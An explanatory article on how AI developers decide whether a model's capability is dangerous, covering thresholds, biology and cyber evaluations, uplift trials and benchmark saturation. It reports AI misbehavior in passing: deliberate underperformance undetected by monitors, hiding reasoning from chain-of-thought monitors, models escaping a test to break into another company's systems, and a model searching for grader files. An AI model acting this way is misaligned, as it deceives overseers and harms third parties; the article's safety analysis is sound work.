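# Deciding whether an AI capability is dangerous when the evidence is unclear

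## What does it mean to call an AI capability dangerous?

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as guiding a person through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computer systems. Companies that build the most advanced models use tests called dangerous capability evaluations to check whether a model has such a capability or is close to having one. The results help them decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or theft of the model and unauthorized actions by it. They include filters on its answers, limits on who gets access, and security around the files that contain it.

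Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. The most common worries are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

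OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks and gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. Most of what people complain about in chatbots is less serious than either document describes, and the companies deal with it under other rules.

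OpenAI puts a capability on its main list only if it meets five conditions. The potential harm must be severe, there must be a plausible path from the capability to the harm, and the capability must be measurable. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or irreparable. The measurement condition is odd, because a capability can fail it and still be dangerous. OpenAI keeps a second list for capabilities that do not yet meet all the conditions, including help with nuclear weapons and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

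### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is what someone can get a model to do by trying hard. Propensity is what the model tends to do. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, given who might use the model, what they want, and what safeguards stand in their way. One of the three can increase while another decreases.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrates the difference between capability, propensity and risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This was a large rise in capability, but Astra's measured propensity to misbehave fell. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6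 Sol. The risk also depends on who gets access and how well the safeguards hold. Evidence about a model's propensities is weaker if the model can hide them, and OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing.

How much propensity matters depends on the harm. In misuse, the human attacker supplies the intent, so the model's good behavior helps only as long as the attacker cannot trick it into complying or steal and retrain it. Propensity is central when the fear is that a model will act against its developer's wishes. For example, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows a model that reaches the company's warning threshold for stealthy behavior to still pass that part of the assessment if Google judges that the model very probably lacks the tendencies that would make the ability harmful.

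Risk also depends on circumstances outside the model. When Google decides whether to release a model that people could misuse, it considers how widely it will deploy the model, how often similar harms have happened before, and what other public models can already do. The last factor is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. The same model can therefore pose little risk behind a company's login page but much more as a free download.

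AI developers set their thresholds by capability, even if risk is what people care about. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of the leading developers called the Frontier Model Forum, explains that capability is easier to measure and presents it as a compromise and an "indirect proxy for risk". Aviation regulators can set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail, but AI has no such record. Calling a capability dangerous therefore means that a model with it could contribute to severe harm if no safeguards were in the way, not that the harm will happen.

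Most of these abilities are also dual-use, meaning they can serve good or bad ends. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a hospital's patient-records software that lets outsiders in. The hospital's engineers would repair the flaw, while a criminal gang would use it to lock the records and demand a ransom. The model does the same work for both and may be unable to distinguish between them. A developer cannot train the model to lose this ability for the gang but keep it for the engineers, so it usually controls access instead. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

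### From threat model to safeguards

Developers get from a vague fear to a decision by a fairly standard series of steps. Biology shows them best.

The work begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how. One common version has a small group with undergraduate science training that wants to make a known disease agent and lacks the practical skill. From this the developer derives a capability threshold, here a model that would significantly help such a group succeed. (The exact wording matters a great deal, and is hard to get right.)

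Nobody can test that directly, since it would mean asking people to make a weapon. Testers instead use proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable stand-ins for the dangerous task. They might have biologists write questions about risky laboratory work and compare the model's answers with those of experts. METR recounts that Anthropic also ran uplift trials for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These trials measure how much better people do a task with the model than with a stated baseline, such as the internet alone.

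A model's score on the proxy tasks depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its full ability through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. If testers make too little effort, a capable model scores poorly. Google tries to test its models with the extra software and computing time that a determined outsider would use.

Someone then has to judge what the score means, because the arithmetic rarely settles it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation. The last step is to put safeguards in place. For the threat in this example, Anthropic plans to block dangerous exchanges with filters, exempt trusted users, reward people who find ways around the filters, and protect the model from theft.

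The part on weapons in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) roughly follows this order. It starts with threat modeling, then covers the company's own assessments and outside testing, and considers whether the model recognized the tests or deliberately underperformed before it reaches a conclusion.

Each step is an inference from the one before, so a mistake near the start undermines every later step. If the threat model assumes a novice but the real danger is a well-funded team of experts, even an excellent test of novices measures the wrong thing. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons because the old text did not closely enough match the threat it had in mind.

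### What the developers call their levels

Three frameworks come up often in this field, and they use different terms. These are the versions in force in early December 2026.

| Framework | Names of the levels | Areas covered | What a developer should do at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Four named thresholds, without numbers or grades | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key domains | Make a strong argument that the risk stays contained |
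| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | High and, above it, Critical | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High: have safeguards before release. Critical: have them during development too |
| Google: Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Critical Capability Levels and, below them, Tracked Capability Levels | Critical: weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research. Tracked: weapons, stealth | Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before release |

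The word "critical" is the most confusing because companies use it differently. OpenAI uses it for the upper of two levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones. Google's Critical Capability Level for weapons concerns help to people with low or medium resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's High level, which is about novices and known threats, than to OpenAI's Critical level. A headline saying that a model has "reached critical" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which company's scale it uses.

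Older writing on Anthropic often refers to "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), especially ASL-3. Anthropic now uses these labels only for the safeguards it already has in place, because it found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. None of its four current thresholds covers cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google both have thresholds for them. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how heavily people rely on the system and what it can access, as well as on its capabilities. OpenAI's version is the oldest of the three now in force, and the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change it.

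### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can miss a real danger, or it can restrict a harmless model. Different people pay for these mistakes.

When a developer misses a real danger, most of the harm falls on strangers, such as people exposed to an outbreak or patients of a hospital whose systems have gone down. Many of them will never have used the model, and none of them had a say in its release. The developer may face lawsuits and lose customers, but its losses would be small compared with theirs.

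When a developer restricts a harmless model, much of the harm falls on the developer itself and its users. Heavy safeguards are expensive. OpenAI said its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, and reported "great cost and delays" to its research from tighter security. That expense may be justified for a model as capable as Astra, but it is wasted on a harmless one. Filters also make mistakes that affect users. Axios reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate work as misuse, which is most likely to happen to defenders whose daily work resembles an attack.

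Anthropic argues that excess caution can also hurt the public. If a careful developer stops and others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The argument has some force, but it also suits a company that wants to keep building, and Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The company that decides whether a capability is dangerous also bears most of the harm from being too careful and only a fraction of the harm from being too lax.

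Any test will either miss some dangerous models or flag some harmless ones, and making it stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because preset tests could miss new risks or prove too conservative. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same complaint about rules based on the computing power used in training, which can miss a small, dangerous model while overwhelming evaluators with large, harmless ones.

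### GPT-2, a judgment before the tests existed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI had a rough threat model, but no threshold and no established test for whether GPT-2 was good enough at any of these tasks to matter. It said it was not sure the decision was right. It released a small version first and larger ones over the following months. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own replication of the full-sized model, so by then the marginal risk of releasing OpenAI's version was close to zero. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

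This judgment about GPT-2 now looks wrong. The model could not have caused harm anywhere near the scale that today's frameworks address. OpenAI also decided in 2025 to handle persuasion, the type of harm at issue, outside its Preparedness Framework, though Google still has a level for harmful manipulation. Delaying the release looks more reasonable given how little was known at the time. The delay lasted nine months, had few downsides and was easy to reverse, and far stronger models did later make machine-written spam and fakery commonplace.

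### The gray zone

Developers now have the tests that OpenAI lacked in 2019, but the results are often inconclusive. They rule a capability in or out by showing, with a stated level of confidence, that a model has reached the threshold or is below it. Results that do neither fall in the gray zone, which Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity".

The evidence about whether a model is dangerous can remain unclear even after its developer has announced a verdict. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked.

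Astra was in the gray zone for only twenty-five days. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. By September 1, OpenAI had run more tests and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. In between, the company had to choose safeguards without knowing the model's level.

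## Why is the danger line hard to define?

More testing took Astra out of the gray zone in under a month, but testing cannot always do this, because some of the ambiguity comes from the wording of the thresholds. Suppose a developer could measure a model's effect perfectly and found that 1 in 100 would-be attackers succeed without the model and 2 in 100 succeed with it. The model doubles their chance of success but raises it by only one percentage point. If the threshold is "significant" help, the developer still can't tell whether the model crosses it.

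### Vagueness and uncertainty

A word is vague when it has borderline cases that no further fact would settle. This differs from uncertainty, where a question has an answer that nobody knows yet. The standard example of vagueness is an ancient Greek puzzle about a heap of sand. One grain is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. But if that is true of every grain added, a million grains are not a heap either, which is absurd. Counting more carefully doesn't help, because someone who hesitates to call eighty grains a heap already knows that there are eighty.

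Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think that a heap begins at an exact number of grains but that nobody can find out what that number is. This is a minority view, and it makes little difference to a developer, who could not find an exact danger line by testing even if one existed.

Both problems appear in a trial that Anthropic describes in its Risk Report of February 2026. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, give or take 13 points, which was 2.53 times the 25% scored by those who had only the internet. Anthropic's line for stronger safeguards was 2.8 times, or a score of about 70%. Since the margin of error runs from 50% to 76%, the model's true effect could be on either side of the line. A trial with more people would reduce that uncertainty, but no trial, however large,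 could show that help becomes significant at 2.8 times rather than at 2 or 4. Anthropic had to choose a number. It could have derived one from an estimate of expected deaths, but it would still have had to choose how many expected deaths are too many.

The companies that write these thresholds know about the problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the biological thresholds of six member companies, all of which use a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material" to describe the help a model would give. The Forum admitted that developers must therefore judge for themselves how much help is acceptable, and that this makes it hard to compare companies' verdicts. It suggested that the industry might agree on a definition. Fourteen months later, Anthropic's newest policy still used the words "significantly help".

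Vague words still have clear cases. A million grains of sand are a heap, and GPT-2 could not have significantly helped anyone make a weapon. Only models near the danger line are hard to classify, but developers now have several of those.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's thresholds for known and for novel chemical and biological weapons each combine five choices. The table shows the choices for each threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

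| Choice | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
| Baseline | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Stages | Making or obtaining the weapon, and deploying it | The whole path from design to dissemination |
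| Amount of help | "Significantly help" | Enough to replace one of a small number (perhaps hundreds) of world-leading specialists |
| Size of harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Changing one of these choices can move the same model across the line. In Microsoft's 2025 framework, which the Forum reproduces, the rating depended partly on whom the model helped. A model counted as High if it gave meaningful help with a known weapon to someone with a science education, and as Critical if it significantly lowered the barriers for someone with little skill.

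Whether a model crosses the danger line also depends on the baseline it is compared with. In an invented example, 10% of people can complete a task with the tools of 2023, 40% with last year's public models and 45% with a new model. The new model's success rate is four and a half times the 2023 rate, but only an eighth higher than the rate with last year's models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that with a moving baseline, each new model can look like a small step while absolute ability keeps climbing. A fixed baseline avoids this but may become too rigid as the world changes, and the Forum leaves the choice open. For its threshold on help with known weapons, Anthropic in 2025 used the online resources of 2023 as the baseline and assumed that the attacker had up to a year. The threshold's current wording includes neither the baseline nor the time limit.

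A developer also has to decide which stages of making a weapon count. In one trial, five teams of three people used Claude Mythos 5, a model from 2026, to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic reports that the teams found the model moderately to highly helpful at most stages, but less so for acquiring and producing the agent, and that every plan had critical gaps. These results suggest that Mythos 5 is below the novel-weapons threshold, because that threshold covers the entire path to a weapon. The model might well be over the line if strong help with a single stage were enough.

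Whether a capability counts as dangerous can also depend on how much harm the definition requires. OpenAI counts thousands of deaths as severe, while Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold starts at the level of COVID-19, which caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths by an estimate Anthropic cites. A weapon that could kill fifty thousand people would meet OpenAI's definition but fall far below Anthropic's threshold. This difference matters most for chemical weapons. Expert chemists rated the help from Mythos 5 at or near specialist level, higher than the typical rating in biology, but Anthropic thinks chemical weapons are less likely to cause a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19.

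### The rewrite of May 2026

Anthropic changed several of these choices at once in May 2026. Before then, the novel-weapons threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new wording requires a model to replace a world-leading specialist, but it lowers the required damage to about that of COVID-19.

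When Anthropic applied the new wording to Mythos 5, it judged that the model could probably speed up expert teams working on a novel biological weapon and materially raise their chances of success. It still placed the model below the threshold because the model could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise. Materially raising an expert team's chances sounds a lot like significant help, and on that criterion the same findings would have put Mythos 5 over the old line, unless the weapons in question were too small to count.

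Anthropic called the change a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the model it released just after the rewrite. It argued that its reasons for placing earlier models under the old threshold would also place them under the new one. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post in his AI newsletter, that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and weakens the policy. The new threshold does require more help from the model, but it also requires less harm, so it is not strictly harder to reach. Even if Anthropic is right about earlier models, a model under the new threshold might have been over the old one, which matters for Mythos 5 in particular.

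The new wording also has borderline cases. In another exercise with Mythos 5, six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert on language models, spent 16 hours designing a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one, and the graders estimated that such work would take 40 to 95 working days without AI. The sample was very small and the task was defensive, but Anthropic considered this the strongest single piece of evidence that the model had reached the threshold. It concluded that replacing world-class experts may now be possible "in a few areas". Anthropic decided that a few areas were not enough to meet the threshold, though the wording does not settle this.

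### "Many hardened real-world critical systems"

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity depends on whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Almost every word of this phrase is vague. If a model breaks into six out of ten systems in a test, that may or may not count as "many", and the answer could change if five of the six run the same underlying software. A "hardened" system might be one with every update installed, or one that also has a security team watching it around the clock. If the testers attack a copy in a laboratory, where nobody is watching, they have to judge whether the result would hold in the real world. A web browser could count as "critical" because it runs on billions of devices, even though lives seldom depend on it, and so could the controls of a water plant, which are rare but vital.

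The line also moves, because a model can break into fewer systems once defenders have repaired the flaws it finds.

### Distance to harm

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how the danger line depends on the actor. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The actor reaches it by climbing a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials, equipment and other resources. A model can supply some of the missing rungs. That may be enough for a state laboratory, but a novice with the same model may still lack most of the ladder.

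Musheno cites a study in which non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Musheno also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed several stages of the work. (A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce, though it may still be too small to worry about.) Models have improved a great deal since then, so the laboratory result may be out of date.

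The ladder makes the question more precise, because a developer has to name an actor and a harm before measuring anything, but it does not remove the vagueness. Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint" on a credible path to harm, and "materially" is no clearer than "significantly".

Defenders can use the same capabilities as attackers. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown software flaws and produced 11 repairs. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days.

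Whether a skill favors attackers or defenders depends largely on who gets the model first and how fast defenders can respond to what they learn. A software company can sometimes release a fix within days, but a new disease can't be countered that quickly. Anthropic says one reason it prioritizes the risk of biological and chemical weapons is that robust defenses against them are hard to build. Its two weapons thresholds are based only on what attackers gain. Anthropic considers the benefits later, when it explains why it thinks the risks of its models are justified.

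### A model, its tools or a whole service

A developer also has to decide what it is classifying. Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are different services built on the same model. Anthropic gives vetted users access to Mythos 5 and offers the public Fable 5, which has filters that catch sensitive questions and, in Anthropic's own apps, pass them to an older model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company blocked almost all questions about biology at launch because skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

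Anthropic treats the underlying model as having reached the known-weapons threshold, although filters would make it hard for an ordinary user of Fable 5 to get that kind of help. The filters would not stop a thief who steals the model's files, and Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the unfiltered model. So whether to classify the underlying model or the filtered product depends partly on which actor the developer is worried about.

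Whether a model is dangerous can also depend on its tools and its user's skill. OpenAI's Critical level for biology, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, includes a model that can make a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the necessary equipment. Among the chemists who tested Mythos 5, those with more expertise got more out of it. Anthropic also expects that better prompts and software around the model would fix some of its weaknesses, such as invented citations. A model can therefore cross a threshold after its release even if nobody retrains it.

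### A sharp line or a graded judgment

A developer can draw a sharp line and accept that its exact position is arbitrary, or it can weigh the evidence case by case.

Laws often use sharp lines. A voting age of eighteen is easy to apply and hard to dispute, even though people's judgment doesn't suddenly improve on that birthday. A numerical threshold such as 2.8 has the same advantages. Staff, competitors and regulators know in advance which result will trigger action, and a company that is late with a product cannot easily justify ignoring the rule. Anthropic's first policy leaned toward this approach. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company defined capability levels in advance and committed to pause if it could not put the matching safeguards in place in time.

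A sharp line can sort models wrongly. Opus 4 scored 2.53 in the trial, and a developer that followed this number alone would have given it the weaker safeguards. Anthropic gave it the stronger ones because, given all the evidence, it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. People can also disagree about what a number measures. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the pace of progress, and the company revised the definition twice between April and July 2026.

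Graded judgment fits such cases better because safeguards can increase with the evidence. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below but close to the novel-weapons threshold, and still added filters on advanced biology research to the public version. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* builds on this decision and proposes that developers keep their thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each new level would have its own borderline cases, but a mistake there would matter less because the safeguards on either side would differ less.

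Outsiders can hardly check a graded judgment, and people under commercial pressure may bend it without noticing. Anthropic again decided, "with some uncertainty", that a later model, Mythos 5.1, fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. MCNAIR, in an outside review, points out that most of the case for that decision rests on weaknesses that human testers saw in the model's ideas, strategic judgment and technical guidance. Another panel might have judged them differently. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

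A company can loosen a sharp line too, but rewriting it leaves a public record. Anthropic printed the old and new wordings of its novel-weapons threshold side by side, which made it easy for Mowshowitz and others to object. When a company keeps the wording but applies it more leniently, critics have much less to compare. This difference is a good reason to keep some sharp lines even where everyone agrees that their position is arbitrary, as long as the developer can still act before a model reaches them.

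## Why do tests often fail to settle the question?

A sharp threshold helps only if the developer can tell which side of it a model is on. Dangerous capability evaluations often leave this unclear, for several different reasons, and fixing one does little about the others. Most of these problems also cast more doubt on low scores than on high ones. A low score counts as a pass because it suggests that the model is below the threshold, and a high score counts as a fail.

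### Nobody can test the whole attack

The proxy tasks that stand in for making a biological weapon cover only parts of the work and leave gaps between them.

SecureBio is a biosecurity organization that writes many of the tests in this field. Its *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* covers three tasks that make up part of the path to an attack. In one, an AI agent divides a DNA sequence into short pieces that a commercial supplier could make and a laboratory could rejoin. In another, it tries to get pieces past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. In the third, it writes code for a laboratory robot.

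Nobody orders any DNA during these tasks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), gives results for the first two. Reflection AI warns that a good score does not show that a supplier would accept the order or that the pieces would join in a real laboratory.

A high score on a proxy task can overstate the danger, since the attacker may still fail at a step that nobody tested. A low score is reassuring only if the step is necessary and the attacker has no other way past it. For example, someone who gets poor DNA designs from a model may know a person who can do them properly.

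### Written tests and hands-on skill

The best-known written test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. It covers what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, many questions include images and many rely on tacit knowledge, which scientists usually learn in the lab rather than from books. In the usual format, each question has four to ten statements, and the model must select every correct one and no others. A random guess on a ten-statement question would be right about once in a thousand tries.

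*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3, the best model when the test came out, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that the top score on the test's questions without images more than quadrupled among models released between November 2022 and April 2025.

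Scores have kept rising since. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full test, higher than every expert who had taken it. By November 2026 free models were at a similar level on the questions without images, where experts score 21.1%. Reflection AI compared thirteen open-weight models and found that GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, while its own model, Beam, scored 52%.

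If these scores carried over to the laboratory, a novice with a good model should do far better there than one without. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial, which Musheno cites, is the largest of its kind.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters against misuse switched off. The participants came from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

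Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

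The main measure, chosen before the trial began, was how many people completed all three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table shows how the groups compared on each task. A ratio above 1 means the AI group succeeded more often, and the 95% interval is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data.

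| Task | Difference in success rate, AI group minus internet group | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Measuring liquids | +4.2 points | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | +13.6 points | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 points | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing the virus | +6.3 points | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
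| Measuring RNA | +3.8 points | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can cite the top row, where slightly fewer people finished the core tasks with the models than without them, even though the models had beaten experts on written tests. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Someone who is worried can cite almost all the other results. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. It succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and among people who attended at least 35 sessions, its advantage on that task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed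 the result in the top row. The interval for that result is consistent with a model that cuts a novice's chances by three quarters and with one that multiplies them by more than two and a half.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had become a problem, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. The trial is fairly good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not transform what ordinary novices could do in a laboratory. It doesn't rule out some help from those models, and it didn't test experts or newer models.

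Models of the same generation made a very large difference to work done at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

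Part of the gap between written tests and laboratory results exists because lab work takes physical skill. Keeping cells free of contamination, for example, is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. But Hong and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a novice is unlikely to notice. An expert might notice them, so the gap could be smaller for the people most able to do harm.

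A high score on a written test is weak evidence of danger, because the user may lack the skill to act on good advice. A low score is more informative, because a model that cannot answer questions about a failed experiment is unlikely to help anyone through one. For years this made written tests an easy way to rule models out as dangerous.

### Saturated tests

That method no longer worked once models stopped getting low scores. A test saturates when scores get so close to the maximum that it no longer separates one model from another. SecureBio found that, on its DNA tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 designed the pieces correctly in every run, and two other models had perfect scores with the laboratory robot. By November 2026, three open-weight models had also reached 100% on the design task in Reflection AI's comparison.

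The best scores on the virology test are not far above half, so models can still improve on it. But that does little to help a developer rule out danger. Once a model outscores the experts, whether with 52% or 95%, the developer can no longer argue that it lacks the knowledge to help a novice.

Models have also outscored experts on harder tests. SecureBio wrote one about the human pathogens that worry biosecurity experts most, and all thirteen models that Reflection AI compared beat the expert reference score of 31%. Another test covers knowledge that only a handful of leading specialists have. Biologists with PhDs averaged below 14% on it, while Beam scored 37.9% and SecureBio measured 53.2% for GPT-5.5.

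When most new models score near the top of a test, they no longer get the low scores that would suggest they lack a dangerous capability, and a high score is almost no evidence that they have one. Reflection AI's Beam outscored the human reference on all four written biology tests the company used, and the company still rated its effect on biological risk as "Limited". That rating may well be right, but the written tests can't show that it is.

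### Leaked questions

A model learns from huge amounts of internet text. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, which researchers call contamination, the model may remember them, and its score then overstates its ability.

People can cheat in the same way. In the desk study, a few participants found questions online from two public tests, Humanity's Last Exam (many subjects) and LAB-Bench (biology). Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on the first test early and asked participants not to look at the answers to the second. Anything a novice can find with a search engine can also end up in a model's training data.

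Test writers can protect their questions by keeping them private, as SecureBio does with many of its own, but then outsiders cannot check whether the questions are any good.

Unlike most problems in this field, a leak of test answers into the training data makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A high score becomes weaker evidence of danger, but a model that scores low even after training on the answers is probably weak. A contaminated benchmark also complicated OpenAI's assessment of Astra. Because a leak gives a developer a convenient reason to dismiss an unwelcome result, outsiders should expect the developer to show that the leak happened and that it changed the score.

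### Weak elicitation

Testers can also underestimate what a model can do. In the desk study, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices either failed to get the better answer or did not trust it. A developer that looked only at the novices' results would have thought the models less capable than they were.

The laboratory trial may have had the same problem. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of sick cells is an obvious thing to show a model. But people who used the models heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells than people who used them lightly.

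A test score also depends on how many attempts are allowed. On the task of getting DNA past screening, Beam averaged 27.9%, but its score rose to 51.6% when Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence. A patient attacker would get closer to the higher score if they could tell which attempt was best.

Models sometimes lose points for trivial reasons that are easy to miss. The standard instructions for several of SecureBio's tests put a dollar sign in front of the answer as a placeholder. Some models copied the dollar sign into their replies, and the scoring software treated those answers as missing until Reflection AI corrected for this.

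Refusals cause a larger problem. A model that declines to answer gets no credit, but an attacker who stole it could train it to stop refusing. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions about human pathogens. If testers score such a model only on the questions it answers, they are comparing models on different sets of questions. GPT-5.5 refused so often in a test of protein design that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. In some runs it refused and then did much of the work anyway.

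All of this makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. High scores are still mostly reliable, because a clever prompt cannot bring out an ability that the model lacks. The exception is a test that gives the model tools or computing time that no realistic attacker could afford.

### Models that notice the test

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this as a limitation of the company's alignment results. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

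OpenAI looks for the problem in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company flags passages where Astra reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, and separates out the cases where the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. This method finds only what the model writes down, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

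A model that notices it is being tested does not always score differently. During the DNA design task, Beam searched its test environment for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers, but found nothing useful. Reflection AI observed almost no such behavior in GLM-5.2, which had a perfect score on the same task.

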